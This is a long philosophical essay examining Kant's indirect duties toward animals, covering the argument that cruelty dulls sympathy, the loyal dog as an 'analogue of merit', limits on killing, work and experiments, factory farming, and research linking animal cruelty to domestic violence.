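Animal ethicists have usually read Kant as though he had written only the lecture. Müller finds this reading in the work of seven ethicists, including Peter Singer and James Rachels. It leads to an objection. *Reconsidering the Status of Animals in Kant's Ethics* (2004), a doctoral dissertation from Michigan State University, states that the theory is weak because it rests on an empirical claim that may not be true. On this reading, if cruelty to animals turned out not to make people worse to one another, nothing would be wrong with it. Whether it does make them worse is a question for psychologists and criminologists, and their evidence could go either way.

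Müller answers that Kant's argument does not depend on this claim. He points out that a lack of sympathy can lead to vices other than cruelty, such as miserliness or arrogance. He also argues, citing the Kant scholar Patrick Kain, that we ought to keep ourselves in good moral condition whatever happens, so the duty to cultivate sympathy holds even if we never need sympathy to treat anyone rightly. Arthur Ripstein and Sergio Tenenbaum, whom he also cites, likewise deny that Kant's views depend so heavily on contingent facts.

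The point about other vices doesn't help much. If the worry is that Kant relies on a prediction about how cruel people will behave, a broader prediction doesn't answer it. The point about moral condition is better, and I think it defeats the objection as animal ethicists usually state it, because it makes cruelty to animals wrong even if the cruel person never goes on to mistreat another person.

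But he still needs the second claim, that cruelty dulls sympathy, and the third, that what it dulls is the same capacity we use with people. The duty to keep one's sympathy in good order forbids cruelty to animals only if such cruelty damages that capacity, as Müller himself says it does. This is a claim about cause and effect in human minds, and experience could refute it. Suppose people's feelings for animals and for humans were entirely separate, so that a man could become completely callous towards dogs and remain as tender as ever towards children. The duty of moral perfection would still hold, but it would no longer forbid him to hurt dogs. Robert Nozick and Allen Wood have each based an objection on this dependence.

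Baranzke calls the argument from cruelty traditional and "not a very convincing argument", because it would fail if someone showed that mistreating animals has no effect on how we treat people. She thinks Kant has a stronger argument because he classes the ban on cruelty as a perfect duty to oneself. On her reading, such duties express a person's identity as a moral being, so how we treat animals tests whether we live up to our own dignity.

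The placement doesn't show why cruelty fails the test. Lying also breaches a perfect duty to oneself, and Kant explains at length what the liar does to himself. For cruelty to animals, his only explanation is the clause that begins with "because", which is about the dulling of sympathy. Without that clause, we would know where Kant places the duty but not why it belongs there. Baranzke also observes that Kant's reasoning about compassion for human beings in §35 strictly parallels his reasoning about cruelty in §17, which makes it harder to treat the latter as an eighteenth-century convention he could have left out.

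A defender might try to remove the psychology by arguing that setting out to enjoy an animal's pain is itself a loss of sympathy, rather than a cause of one, just as telling a lie is an instance of dishonesty. Nobody can aim both to enjoy suffering and to be troubled by it. This argument would work quite well against the sadist, though it assumes that he has a duty to cultivate sympathy with animals. It would not work against the carter who overloads his horse because he is in a hurry, whom Kant also condemns. It also isn't what Kant wrote. He describes a feeling that grows dull and a predisposition that disappears "little by little", which are processes that take time and that we learn about by observing people.

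So the published argument does depend on psychology, though on less of it than the standard reading supposes. It is less clear how much this should trouble a Kantian. Timmermann remarks that indirect duties bring an element of consequentialism into Kant's ethics, meaning that what we ought to do comes to depend on effects. Kant might not have objected. He says in the introduction to the *Metaphysics of Morals* that applying moral principles to human beings means taking account of their particular nature, which we know only from experience (6:217). He does this with another perfect duty to oneself, forbidding drunkenness because it leaves a man temporarily unable to use his powers sensibly (6:427). The ban depends on this empirical fact about alcohol and would not apply to a drink without that effect, but nobody reads it as a prediction that the drunkard will harm others.

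The comparison also shows where Kant's case is weaker. Drink affects everybody within the hour, whereas cruelty changes people slowly, if at all, and probably not all equally. A kind woman who kicks a dog once in a temper may be no less kind afterwards, and then it is difficult to say what she has damaged. Kant could answer that the principle she acted on is what matters, and that a person who made it her policy to allow herself such kicks would grow callous. This is plausible, but it makes the single kick wrong because of a policy she may not have.

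Kant has a better reply to the man who insists that hurting animals has no effect on him. The Episodic Section comes straight after Kant's discussion of the duty to know oneself, where he demands that we examine whether our hearts are good or evil. A few pages later he calls the depths of the human heart unfathomable (6:447). Zanchet argues that the duty not to deceive oneself is Kant's most useful resource for the protection of animals, and it applies well here. A man whose sympathy has dulled is badly placed to notice, because he would need that sympathy to recognize the change. He therefore has good reason to distrust his own report. But this reason for caution is only as strong as the evidence that hurting animals can dull sympathy.

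## What does Kant mean by calling animals analogues of humanity?

In the lecture, Kant makes another argument about animals besides the one about dulled sympathy. He calls animals an "analogue of humanity" because they behave in ways that resemble human conduct, and he tells his students that we practise our duties to people when we respond rightly to the resemblance. The published passage of 1797 omits the phrase and keeps only a remark about gratitude to old horses and dogs, but Kant's best-known example comes from the lecture's argument.

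### The loyal dog

Kant calls a dog's long and faithful service "an analogue of merit" (27:459) in Peter Heath's translation, which *Kant on Our Duty to Animals* (2018) quotes and defends. His argument starts from how a master should treat a human servant. In the *Metaphysics of Morals* Kant defines merit as doing more than the law could force one to do, with reward as its proper consequence (6:227). A coachman who sits up all winter with his sick employer has merit, and the employer ought to see that he does not starve in old age. A dog cannot have merit in this sense, because it has no duties to exceed. But its behavior, guarding the house for ten years and following its master out in all weathers, looks very much like devotion. Kant concludes that the master should respond as he would to a servant's devotion and look after the dog until it dies. Doing so cultivates the disposition that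 his duties to people require.

If the master has the dog shot instead, he breaches no duty to it, because the dog "is incapable of judgment". Kant gave a different reason twenty years later in §16, where he asks whether a being has a will that can bind us. The lecture's remark is only half a sentence long, and it seems to mean that the dog cannot form the thought that its master has treated it badly. On its own that would be a poor reason, because a newborn baby cannot form the thought either, and Kant did not doubt that parents have duties to their children.

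In Heath's translation, a master who shoots his dog damages "the kindly and humane qualities in himself", where other translators write that he damages his humanity. Heath's wording is safer because "humanity" in the *Groundwork* means our rational nature, and shooting the dog makes the man less humane but no less rational.

Kant adds that a master who turns out his ass or his dog because it can no longer earn its keep shows a small mind, and he praises the Greeks for the fable of the ass and the bell of ingratitude. In the usual version, a town hangs up a bell for anyone who has suffered from ingratitude, and an abandoned old animal pulls the rope by accident. The judges then order its owner to feed it. The story fits Kant's idea of an analogue because the ass doesn't know what the bell is for, but the townspeople treat the ringing as a complaint, as they would if a person had rung it. But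 the judges rule in the ass's favor, and Kant would have to say that they were holding the owner to a duty he owed to himself.

### Hogarth's boy and Leibniz's insect

Kant describes Hogarth's *Four Stages of Cruelty* (1751) as a progression in which a child pinches the tail of a dog or cat, drives his cart over a child when he is a grown man, and finally commits murder. Either Kant or his note-taker has slightly misremembered the second print. In it Tom Nero, now a coachman, beats his fallen horse, while a different driver, who has fallen asleep, runs over and kills the child. Kant thought the series would make an impressive lesson for children. He does not mention a boy in the first print who offers Tom his tart if he will leave a dog alone.

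Kant's example of kindness is Leibniz, who took a tiny creature from a tree to observe it and then put it back on its leaf so that he would not harm it. In the lecture Kant explains that a humane man would be sorry to destroy such a creature for no reason. He retells the story in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788) with a different motive: Leibniz has learned something by looking at the insect, and so feels as if he had received a benefit from it (5:160). Leibniz is grateful in this version, although the insect has done far less than the dog to earn gratitude.

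Kant also says that the more we observe animals the more we love them, because we see how well they care for their young. He thinks it is then hard even to think of being cruel to a wolf.

The dog's service resembles a human virtue, and a wolf feeding her cubs resembles a human mother, but an insect on a leaf hardly resembles a human, so it stretches the idea of an analogue. If Leibniz's kindness involves any likeness, it is only that the insect is alive and organised for its own way of living. The story illustrates the character Kant wants people to have better than it supports the argument from analogy.

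### What animals have and what they lack

Kant does not define "analogue" in the lecture, but he explains analogy in two later books. In the *Prolegomena* (1783), his short introduction to the *Critique of Pure Reason*, he says that people usually take an analogy to be an imperfect likeness between two things. He means a perfect likeness between two *relations*, and the things themselves may be entirely unlike (4:357). In the *Critique of Judgment* (1790) he applies this to animals (5:464). People build houses and beavers build dams. We know what produces the house, namely reason. We do not know directly what produces the dam, so we treat it as an unknown in a proportion:

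human reason : house = *x* : dam

We may call whatever leads a beaver to build its dam an "analogue of reason", because it stands to the dam as reason stands to a house built by a human. Kant usually calls it instinct, and he insists that it differs in kind from reason. We can't infer that beavers reason just because human builders must. Yet he thinks analogy does allow us to infer that beavers act on representations, something like perceptions of their surroundings that guide what they do, and that they are not the machines Descartes took them to be.

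Sargentis points to Kant's claim that animals and humans, despite their difference, belong to the same genus as living beings. Representations are common to that genus, so Kant allows us to infer that animals have them from the resemblance between their outward behaviour and ours. He does not allow us to infer that animals have reason in the same way, because reason distinguishes humans within the genus.

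Kant therefore grants animals sensations, desires and a kind of imagination. He also thinks they make choices, though their impulses determine these choices. But he denies that they can form concepts or judge, or that they have self-consciousness. He illustrates the difference in a 1762 essay on the forms of logical inference. A dog tells the roast from the loaf because the two affect it differently and arouse different desires, but it does not recognise *that* they differ, which would require a judgement (2:60). Similarly, a dog turned out by its master would feel cold and hungry and want to go back inside, but it could not think that an old servant should not be treated this way.

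Critics doubt that this is enough to explain what animals do. Kropka (2021), in the undergraduate thesis *Kantian Approaches to Animals and Obligations*, draws on the philosopher Naomi Fisher's account of Kant on animal minds and points to New Caledonian crows, which choose and shape sticks to get prey out of trees. That should be difficult for creatures without concepts. Heather Fieldhouse, in the dissertation *Reconsidering the Status of Animals in Kant's Ethics*, thinks the evidence shows that animals have understanding and possibly some prudential reason, the ability to work out how to get what one wants. Kant may well have been wrong about crows, but his moral conclusion would still hold, because it depends on whether a being can follow a moral law, and Fieldhouse agrees that animals lack that kind of reason.

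In the lecture, Kant says that animal acts can arise from the same *principium*, or principle, as human ones. He cannot mean reason. Sargentis looks for the shared principle in *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793), where Kant says that human beings have a predisposition to "animality". This predisposition needs no reason and includes drives to preserve oneself, to have offspring and look after them, and to live in company with others (6:26). Animals share these drives. The wolf's care for her cubs belongs to the second, and a dog's attachment to its master presumably to the third.

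In human beings, Kant says, this predisposition is good and helps us follow the moral law. Sargentis argues that it can be good in this way only in a being that also has reason, so a dog's sociability has no moral value of its own. But because the same drives help make up a moral life in us, we tend to see the dog's conduct as though it followed a moral principle, and we often feel love and sympathy without regard to the difference. This reading relies on books Kant wrote at least fifteen years after the lecture, and nothing in the student notes confirms it, but it does explain why he mentions a common principle.

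Kant thinks a dog with a broken leg really is in pain, though it only behaves *as if* it had merit or loyalty. Broadie and Pybus therefore understate what he says about feeling when they take the analogy to mean only that animals behave as if they had the psychological states we associate with people.

### Gratitude to an old horse

In 1797 Kant counts it indirectly among our duties to be grateful to horses and dogs that have grown old working for us, "just as if they were members of the household" (6:443). He no longer speaks of rewarding a dog for something like merit. *Kantianism for Animals* notes that Plutarch had already recommended such gratitude.

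It is surprising that Kant asks for gratitude here. Elsewhere in the lectures he says that we are grateful for the good intention behind a favour as well as for the favour itself, and more grateful the more effort it took. In the *Doctrine of Virtue* he defines gratitude as *honouring a person* for a benefit that person has done us (6:454), and he holds that we can respect only persons. By this definition nobody can be grateful to a horse, so Kant needs the words "as if". The owner feels and acts towards the horse as he would towards a human helper, and this keeps him capable of real gratitude when a person has earned it.

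Müller thinks modern readers find Kant's comparison of the horse to "members of the household" more touching than they should. He explains that the German word, *Hausgenossen*, used to mean the lowest class of farm labourers, who owned no house, land or livestock and could not use the village's common land. On his reading, Kant compares the horse to someone whom the community hardly owed anything. A farmer did not strictly owe such a labourer gratitude, though being grateful would show that he was good at cultivating the feeling.

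*Hausgenosse* had an ordinary meaning as well as the legal one. In Luther's Bible, which Kant knew from childhood, St Paul tells the Ephesians that they are God's *Hausgenossen*, and he is plainly welcoming them into a family. Kant's remark about a horse that has worked for the same people all its life fits this ordinary sense at least as well. Müller's conclusion would not follow from the legal sense either. A landless labourer had few rights in the village, but in Kant's ethics he is a person, and a farmer who benefited from his kindness would owe him gratitude as he would anyone else. The horse's standing is low because Kant says only that we should treat it *as if* it belonged to the household, not because he compares it to a *Hausgenosse*.

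### Does Kant ask us to act on a mistake?

Fieldhouse thinks the analogy undermines the advice Kant bases on it. On her reading, we connect the suffering of animals with the suffering of people because we mistake a duty to ourselves for a duty to the animal, and cruelty to animals hardens us towards people only because we make this connection. The obvious remedy would be to train ourselves out of the mistake. Someone who fully understood that a dog is not a servant could shoot it when it grew old and still treat his servants well. Kant instead leaves the mistake uncorrected and tells us to act carefully because of it, which Fieldhouse calls "damage control, rather than prevention".

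The objection treats the amphiboly and the analogy as the same thing. The amphiboly is the belief that we owe something to the dog, and Kant does want us to give that up. The analogy is the likeness that leads us to the belief. People who mix up twins can learn to tell them apart and still rightly notice that they look alike. Sargentis, who puts the analogy at the root of the amphiboly, can accept this distinction, because the cause of an error need not be an error itself.

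Kant thinks dogs feel pain, so a person who pities a suffering dog has made no mistake that needs to be unlearned. A follower of Descartes, as he is usually read, could offer the prevention Fieldhouse asks for by teaching us that a yelp means no more than the squeak of a hinge. On Kant's view, that lesson is false. The training would also consist of watching animals suffer until it no longer troubled us, which is the damage he warns against. *Kant on Our Duty to Animals* makes the related point that a person dealing with a dog uses the skills and habits he developed for dealing with other people.

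This reply depends on the claim that we have a single capacity for feeling for both animals and people. Surgeons learn to cut without flinching and are not noticeably unkind at home, which suggests that people can sometimes confine their lack of feeling to one setting. But a surgeon cuts to help, so his training does not teach him to disregard suffering in general.

Fieldhouse's objection is stronger when applied to gratitude. The old dog's pain is real, but on Kant's account its merit is not, so a master who feels grateful to it is responding to something that isn't there. *Kant on Our Duty to Animals* argues that if we treat loyalty in animals as worthless, it becomes doubtful how much we value it in people. That suspicion would be fair for most masters, but not for one who accepted Kant's view of animals, because he would think the dog had never been loyal in the sense in which people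 are. He could put it down without disrespecting loyalty. Kant might answer that such a man should keep the dog anyway, as practice, but the practice works best on people who do not already hold Kant's view of animals.

### How much likeness is enough?

The lecture also leaves open which likenesses count. Kropka easily sees why Kant forbids overworking a horse, since overworking a labourer is wrong too. She finds it much harder to see how he can allow us to slaughter animals quickly, because the nearest human parallels are murder and euthanasia, and she takes Kant's ethics to rule out both. She wonders whether an animal we regard as food no longer reminds us of ourselves, but then its protection would depend on how we choose to look at it. The dog passage suggests another answer. The master ought to keep his dog because it has served him, and a pig fattened for the table has done nothing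 that resembles service. On this reading, the argument from analogy protects animals that have worked for us, and all others are protected only by the argument from sympathy.

Dolls and robots raise the question of whether a likeness to people or animals is enough when there is no feeling behind it. In *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights*, Flattery sets out an argument that several ethicists of technology, most famously Kate Darling but also Mark Coeckelbergh, have taken from Kant's example of the dog. If treating animals badly makes us likelier to treat people badly, the same may be true of robots that look and act like people or animals, and then we have a reason to protect such robots even if they feel nothing. In Kant's strict sense a robot dog is no analogue, because it isn't alive, so we cannot infer from its yelp that it has any representations. Müller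 similarly holds that animals are proper objects of sympathy and unfeeling things are not. *Social Robots and Society* describes a debate over whether robots have morally relevant properties or only imitate or represent them, and a doll seems only to represent them. But Kant's argument is about the effect on the person. A boy who believes that the robot is in pain and goes on kicking it damages himself as much as if he were kicking a dog. An engineer who knows that it feels nothing is only ignoring a noise. Even so, his knowledge may not protect him completely, since Darling found that people hesitated to smash even a simple robot after hearing a story that gave it a personality. So for anyone who believes the robot feels pain, the likeness is enough, and a dog's real pain adds nothing to the wrong that Kant describes. Flattery accepts much of the argument for protecting robots, but concludes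 that its supporters also have some reason not to build robots of this kind.

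## What does Kant's view allow us to do to animals?

Right after the sentence on cruelty in §17, Kant says that people may kill animals and make them work, within limits, but he condemns a certain kind of experiment (6:443). He says we are authorised to kill animals and make them work, and earlier in the *Metaphysics of Morals* he explains that we are authorised to do whatever no duty forbids (6:222). So to permit killing a pig, he only has to show that no duty forbids it, not that it is a good thing to do. The only duties that could forbid it are those people owe to themselves and to one another, such as a duty to the pig's owner.

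### Killing

Kant writes that human beings may kill animals "quickly (without pain)". His German phrase, *ohne Qual*, means "without torment", which is slightly less demanding. He does not explain the condition, but it follows from his account of sympathy. If a pig dies from a single blow, the slaughterer sees no suffering that he has to ignore, so his sympathy is not weakened. The pig loses the rest of its life, but Kant does not count that as a reason against killing it.

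Kant does not say in 1797 what we may kill animals for. In the lecture, after discussing people who experiment on living animals, he adds that "any such cruelty for sport cannot be justified" (27:460). Tonetto (2017), in *Kant's Concept of Indirect Duties and Environmental Ethics*, takes this remark to condemn hunting for sport. Cholbi (2014), in *A Direct Kantian Duty to Animals*, also cites it and lists killing for sport among the things Kant opposed. But the remark does not mention hunting, and Camenzind's reading of it as a remark about experiments fits the context better. Kant would certainly condemn a hunter who lets his dogs tear a fox apart for fun, but a hunter who enjoys stalking deer and kills them with one clean shot seems to do only what Kant permits.

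Another remark in the lecture is more awkward for him. Kant tells his students that butchers and doctors in England do not sit on juries because being used to the sight of death has hardened them. If that is true, even painless killing can damage the person who does it for a living. Criminologists have since tested this idea in places with slaughterhouses. Kant might say that a careful butcher gets used to death without getting used to suffering. But a juror in a murder trial has to take a death seriously, so Kant must have thought the butcher had lost something that mattered. He never asks whether people who eat meat may leave the killing to someone it damages.

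### Work

Kant lets us use animals for work that does not strain them beyond their capacities, and adds in brackets that it should be the kind of work people must also put up with. This condition has the same basis as the one on killing. A driver who flogs an exhausted horse has to ignore its stumbling, while a farmer can plough with a rested horse without ignoring anything of the kind. The comparison with human labour also recalls the argument from analogy, since a man can judge what to demand of his horse by what he would demand of a farmhand.

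That standard was not high in the eighteenth century, when farmhands worked from dawn to dusk in summer. It also limits only effort. A horse that walks in a circle to turn a mill every day for ten years might never have to work beyond its strength. Kant's condition on work does not protect it from boredom or loneliness. His general ban on cruelty might, but only if the owner notices that the horse suffers from them.

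### Experiments

In the lecture Kant says that people who experiment on living animals certainly act cruelly, but that their aim is praiseworthy. He says they can justify the cruelty because animals count as instruments for human use. In 1797 he leaves out this justification and abhors agonising experiments "for the sake of mere speculation" when the experimenter could reach the same end without them. By speculation he means seeking theoretical knowledge with no practical use in view.

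For example, travelling lecturers of the time put a bird in a glass vessel and pumped out the air to show audiences that animals cannot live without it. The Scottish lecturer James Ferguson thought this too shocking for anyone with a spark of humanity, and used a bladder instead of a bird. His audience learned the same thing, so by Kant's rule the lecturers who went on using birds were not justified in suffocating them.

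Kant's sentence condemns experiments that are both merely speculative and avoidable, which leaves two cases open. In the first, a surgeon practises a useful operation on a conscious dog when a corpse would do. Kant ought to forbid this as well, because the surgeon would be ignoring agony for no reason. In the second, a naturalist can satisfy his curiosity only by hurting animals. Camenzind interprets Kant strictly here, as requiring that the experiment bring an important benefit to science or society and cause the animals as little harm as possible. The word "mere" supports this reading, because it suggests that Kant thought curiosity a poor excuse for causing agony.

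In another paper Camenzind goes further than Kant, arguing that agonising experiments are wrong even when they serve a purpose that morality requires. He points out that they violate a perfect duty to oneself, which a good purpose is not supposed to override. Kant could answer that an anatomist who is troubled by what he does, and does it only to help the sick, keeps his sympathy. But Kant had said that doctors become hardened, so he was probably not confident that this sympathy would last.

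Defenders of Kant often compare his rules with the "3Rs", which the British scientists William Russell and Rex Burch proposed in 1959 and which now guide much of the law on animal research. Replacement means using no animals where another method would work, reduction means using no more animals than the experiment needs, and refinement means harming them as little as possible. Kant's condition about reaching the end by other means is very close to replacement, and his objection to agony fits refinement. He never mentions how many animals an experimenter may use, and his argument supports reduction only to the extent that using each further animal weakens the experimenter's sympathy.

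According to Camenzind, most European regulations now require weighing the harm to the animals against the benefit to people, a step Kant's rules lack. Suppose the only way to develop a slightly better hay fever remedy is to cause forty monkeys severe pain. If the researchers use as few monkeys and cause as little pain as the work allows, the experiment satisfies Kant's conditions and the 3Rs. A regulator who weighs harm against benefit could still refuse permission. On Kant's view, the monkeys' pain does not count in itself, so it cannot be weighed against the benefit.

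Kant could only weigh the damage to the researchers' sympathy, and Müller argues that the benefit to patients would outweigh this too. If sympathy matters because it helps us fulfil our duties to people, it would make little sense to withhold help from people in order to preserve it. This argument is convincing for the duty to exercise sympathy, but less so for the ban on cruelty, which is a perfect duty, whereas helping others is an imperfect one. A host who could please his guests with a dish that requires tormenting a goose can cook them something else. The hay fever case is harder, because the researchers have no other way to help the same patients.

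### Kant beside Singer and Regan

Some of Kant's defenders think that his view differs little in practice from modern theories that give animals moral weight of their own. Camenzind cites Patrick Kain, who doubts that Kant's theory demands much less regard for animals than its rivals. He also cites Matthew Altman, who compared Kant with Peter Singer and Tom Regan on killing animals for food, working them, hunting them and experimenting on them, and found no contradiction.

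Singer is a utilitarian, so he judges actions by how well they satisfy the interests of everyone they affect. He gives equal weight to similar interests, whether they belong to people or animals. Regan holds that an animal with experiences and a welfare of its own has the same inherent value as a person, and therefore an equal right to respectful treatment. In his view, nobody may override that right for a larger total benefit.

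| | Kant | Singer | Regan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painless slaughter | Permitted | Sometimes permitted, if the animal lived well and had no sense of its own future | Wrong |
| Draught work within the animal's strength | Permitted | Permitted if the benefits outweigh the burden on the animal | Wrong if it treats the animal as a mere resource |
| Useful but painful research | Permitted if there is no other way to reach the end | Permitted only if the benefits outweigh the harm | Wrong |
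| Hunting for sport | No clear verdict, but cruelty for fun is wrong | Wrong in most cases, since the animal loses more than the hunter gains | Wrong |
| Abandoning an old dog | Wrong, as ingratitude | Wrong if the dog loses more than the owner saves | Wrong, as a failure to respect the dog |

The table's entries for Singer and Regan on draught work and old dogs apply their principles, since neither is known for a verdict on these cases. The table supports Camenzind against Altman. Regan's theory requires us to give up meat and invasive experiments altogether, while Kant allows both. Kant agrees with Singer that some experiments are permissible, but Singer would stop the hay fever experiment. Since Kant gives an animal's interests no weight of their own, Camenzind also rejects Altman's claim that human interests do not automatically override an animal's.

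Kant may be the strictest of the three about the old dog. Camenzind notes that no current animal welfare law goes as far as his demand for gratitude to old horses and dogs. This demand also limits when Kant permits killing. In the lecture, the master who shoots his dog acts badly even though a shot can be quick and painless, so a painless death does not make it acceptable to kill an animal that has served us well. A utilitarian might allow the master to have the dog put down if its last years would bring it little pleasure and cost him a great deal, but Kant would still object to the ingratitude.

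Lara Denis says Kant's view has another advantage, since its duties extend even to insects, as in the story of Leibniz and the leaf. Camenzind answers that utilitarians must also consider insects if they are sentient, and that some recent research suggests they are.

### Factory farming

Kant knew farms where people saw their animals every day. Most people who now eat chicken never see one alive, and the world slaughtered about 66 billion chickens in 2017, according to United Nations figures cited in *Hope and Despair at the Kantian Chicken Factory* (Chignell 2020). According to Cholbi, the Kantians Dan Egonsson and Lara Denis believe that Kant's position would condemn factory farming. The case is easy to make if we imagine Kant visiting a battery farm, where workers cut the birds' beaks and keep them in crowded cages. He could hardly call this treatment anything but violent and cruel.

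The objection concerns what the people involved do to themselves. The British philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that if someone has almost any serious and legitimate motive, their act need not show a cruel or insensitive character. Müller applies this to a slaughterhouse worker who needs the wage. She takes no pleasure in the animals' suffering, may be sorry for them every day, and would still help an injured dog outside work. Müller concludes that she is neither cruel nor hardening herself, and that Kant therefore has no grounds to criticize her until her regret begins to fade.

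Müller's point about cruelty depends on a narrow definition of it as enjoying the sight of suffering. He cites Timothy Hsiao, who argues that industrial farming is therefore not cruel. *On a Failed Defense of Factory Farming*, a reply to Hsiao, contends that it is cruel even by Hsiao's own definition, because people can generally meet their nutritional needs without meat and so nothing justifies the suffering. Kant also used the word more broadly than Müller does. He called anatomists cruel although their aim was praiseworthy, and he cannot have meant that they all enjoyed the suffering. On his usage, a worker can treat a hen cruelly even while wishing the job did not require it.

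Kant's remark about butchers counts against Müller on the separate question of whether the worker damages herself. Kant evidently expected the regret to fade in people who kill every day. If it does, she fails in a duty to herself. Her employer and her customers may also fail in a duty to her, because they pay her for work that weakens her sympathy.

Müller's point about buyers is harder to answer. A shopper who buys a packet of chicken perceives no suffering, so he has no sympathetic feeling to ignore, and his character stays as it was. If he reads about the sheds, is troubled, and goes on buying, he begins to resemble the carter who minds that his horse is limping but drives on. On Kant's argument, he now has a reason to stop that he lacked before, so it looks as though he would have done better not to read about the sheds.

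Altman (2019), in *Animal Suffering and Moral Salience*, gives three replies to the charge that Kant rewards wilful ignorance. He argues that buyers support a system that harms its workers, that people who make a habit of ignorance are more likely to overlook harm to other people, and that choosing to remain ignorant is a failure to govern one's own mind.

Altman's reply about workers applies to factory farming as it is, but a company could avoid it. Chignell imagines a "Kantian Chicken Factory", a fast-food company whose managers believe they have no duties to animals. Its suppliers carefully follow the rules that protect workers, but keep the birds in dark, crowded sheds and cut their throats by machine. If the suppliers also automated enough of the work that no employee had to watch, Altman's reply would no longer apply, though the birds would suffer as much as before.

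His other two replies work against people who choose not to know. A man who changes the subject whenever someone mentions battery hens suspects that the facts would trouble him, so he already treats them as relevant to what he should do. Kant's duties to know ourselves and not to deceive ourselves apply to him. But even Zanchet, who relies on the duty against self-deception to protect animals, acknowledges that Kant's theory has limits in protecting their welfare. One limit concerns the shopper who has never wondered how chickens live. He hasn't deceived himself, and everyone is ignorant of many things. To explain why he ought to learn how chickens live, we would have to say why it matters, and Kant cannot give the obvious answer, that the hens are suffering.

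A Kantian might still say that paying attention to others is a useful capacity, which we should practise on animals too. Lara Denis holds that we have an imperfect duty to stay informed about how our actions affect others. Müller doubts that this covers hens. We need to notice how other people really feel because we have a duty to help them, but we have no such duty to animals, so he sees no reason why practising on them should require us to look closely. It would be enough to respond well to whatever we happen to see.

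Kant has an advantage over Singer, though, when the buyer does know. Chignell imagines a company that orders a million chickens a month to meet a demand of almost 20 million sandwiches, and changes its order only if demand drops below 19.9 million. One customer who stops buying will almost certainly not save a single bird. If an act's wrongness depends on its consequences, it is hard to explain why she should not buy a sandwich. Chignell notes that utilitarians face this problem, while some other theories, such as those concerned with character, do not. Kant's view also avoids it here, because if she feels for the birds and buys the sandwich anyway, her choice affects her sympathy whether or not the company changes its order.

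### Where our good and the animals' good diverge

Müller extends the argument beyond farming. He sorts acts by whether they are good or bad for animals and whether they are good or bad for natural capacities, such as sympathy and gratitude, that help us act morally. In his view, Kant has to encourage acts that are good for these capacities, discourage acts that are bad for them, and be indifferent to the rest, regardless of what happens to the animals. The table below lists Müller's cases, except for acts that make no difference to animals.

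| | Good for our capacities | Neutral for our capacities | Bad for our capacities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good for animals | Acting on sympathy with them, or being grateful to them | Müller gives no case | Confronting the full extent of their suffering, until we grow numb or start to hate people |
| Bad for animals | Sacrificing a bull to thank a god, or taking a panicking cat for drives | Buying meat without ever perceiving the suffering behind it | Being cruel or ungrateful to them |

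Kant's argument is strongest where the two kinds of good coincide, but Müller's other cases are meant to show that they often do not.

In the first case, worshippers sacrifice a bull to the Greek gods, or a host kills a sheep to honour a guest who has been generous to him. Killing the animal lets them practise gratitude, which is good for them. This supports Müller's argument less than he thinks. Kant already allows people to kill animals painlessly, so the case adds no new harm that he would have to accept. He doesn't have to encourage the killing either, because the duty to cultivate gratitude is imperfect. The host can choose how to express his thanks, and he could serve a meal without meat.

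A better example is a cat that panics and begins to pant when its owner takes it for a drive. A panting cat can look as if it is smiling, so the owner thinks it is having a wonderful time. He is delighted for it, and decides that more drives would be a good way to cultivate his sympathy. Müller argues that Kant has no grounds for objecting, since a person with that expression would be enjoying herself, and the owner is therefore practising the right response to people.

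Most moral theories would excuse the owner if his mistake was honest. Most would also give him a reason to find out how the cat feels, because it may be suffering, but Kant gives him none. A neighbour who recognised the panic would be troubled by it, and she ought to cultivate her sympathy by acting on it and telling him. So Kant's account helps the cat only if someone who understands cats sees it.

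The last kind of case involves acts that help animals but harm us. Someone who investigates farms and laboratories to change them may see so much suffering that she can no longer feel for anyone, which psychologists call compassion fatigue. She may also come to despise the people responsible, and Kant warns against misanthropy and losing respect for any individual person. Müller infers that Kant's view requires her to look away.

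That goes too far, because a nurse can suffer from compassion fatigue too, and Kant, who tells us to visit sickrooms, would hardly tell her never to enter one. He would more likely tell her to rest before she lost the ability to care about her patients, and the investigator could follow the same advice. But the nurse must also consider her patients when deciding how long to rest, because she owes them her help. On Kant's view, the investigator owes the animals nothing, so she need only consider how much she can bear to see.

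## Does cruelty to animals lead to violence against people?

Kant's prediction in the lecture resembles what criminologists now call the violence graduation hypothesis, the claim that people who are cruel to animals go on to be violent to people. Campaigners call the wider connection between animal cruelty and violence to people "the Link".

People who speak of the Link may mean that cruelty to animals and violence to people occur together, that the cruelty comes first, or that it causes the violence by dulling sympathy. Some also hope that children taught to be kind to animals will be kinder to one another. A survey of violent men can show that the two occur together, but not whether cruelty to animals made the men violent.

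### Pets in violent homes

The largest body of evidence comes from shelters for women who have left violent partners. *Animal-Inclusive Protection Order Statutes*, an article on laws that let courts protect pets along with their owners, reports that in early surveys, most of them in a single American shelter, between 25 and 86 per cent of the women said their abuser had harmed or threatened their pets. It gives a figure of 89 per cent for a later survey of 17 Canadian shelters. The wording of the question probably accounts for part of the range. In a 1998 survey, 71 per cent of the women said their partner had threatened, injured or killed a pet. In another, which asked about punching, choking, shooting and similar acts, the figure was 43 per cent.

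These percentages mean little unless we know how often men who do not abuse their partners hurt pets. The early surveys had no comparison group, but later studies did. *Animal Cruelty and Neighborhood Conditions* (Reese, Vertalka and Richard, 2020) cites a comparison in which 53 per cent of abused women reported cruelty to their pets, against 13 per cent of women who had not been abused. *Animal Abuse as an Indicator of Domestic Violence* (Mota-Rojas, Monsalve and colleagues, 2022) describes interviews with 102 women in Australia who owned pets. Among those with violent partners, 52.9 per cent had seen the partner abuse an animal, compared with none of the others.

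The gap is wide in both comparisons, so the two kinds of violence very likely occur together in families. The size of the gap is less certain, since the rate among women without violent partners was 13 per cent in one study and zero in the other. Women in shelters may also have suffered worse violence than most abused women.

The shelter studies also suggest a reason for the overlap that has little to do with Kant. Mota-Rojas and colleagues explain that many abusers hurt a pet to frighten or control a woman, and that some women stay with a violent man because the shelter will not take the dog. In such cases the cruelty is part of the violence against the woman, not a stage on the way to it. A man who kills his wife's dog to punish her evidently lacks sympathy for either of them, but nothing suggests that he lost it by mistreating dogs.

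Police records show a looser connection. Addington (2022), in *Understanding the differences between intentional animal cruelty and neglect*, analysed more than 8,700 offences reported to the FBI, of which two-thirds were neglect and one-third intentional cruelty. Another crime was involved in 3 per cent of the neglect cases and one in five of the intentional cases. Almost 40 per cent of the other crimes in the intentional cases were violence against a person, which is roughly eight violent crimes for every hundred cases of intentional cruelty. But the records link only crimes that police logged as one incident, so these figures leave out violence the same person committed on another occasion.

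### How much does a cruel act reveal?

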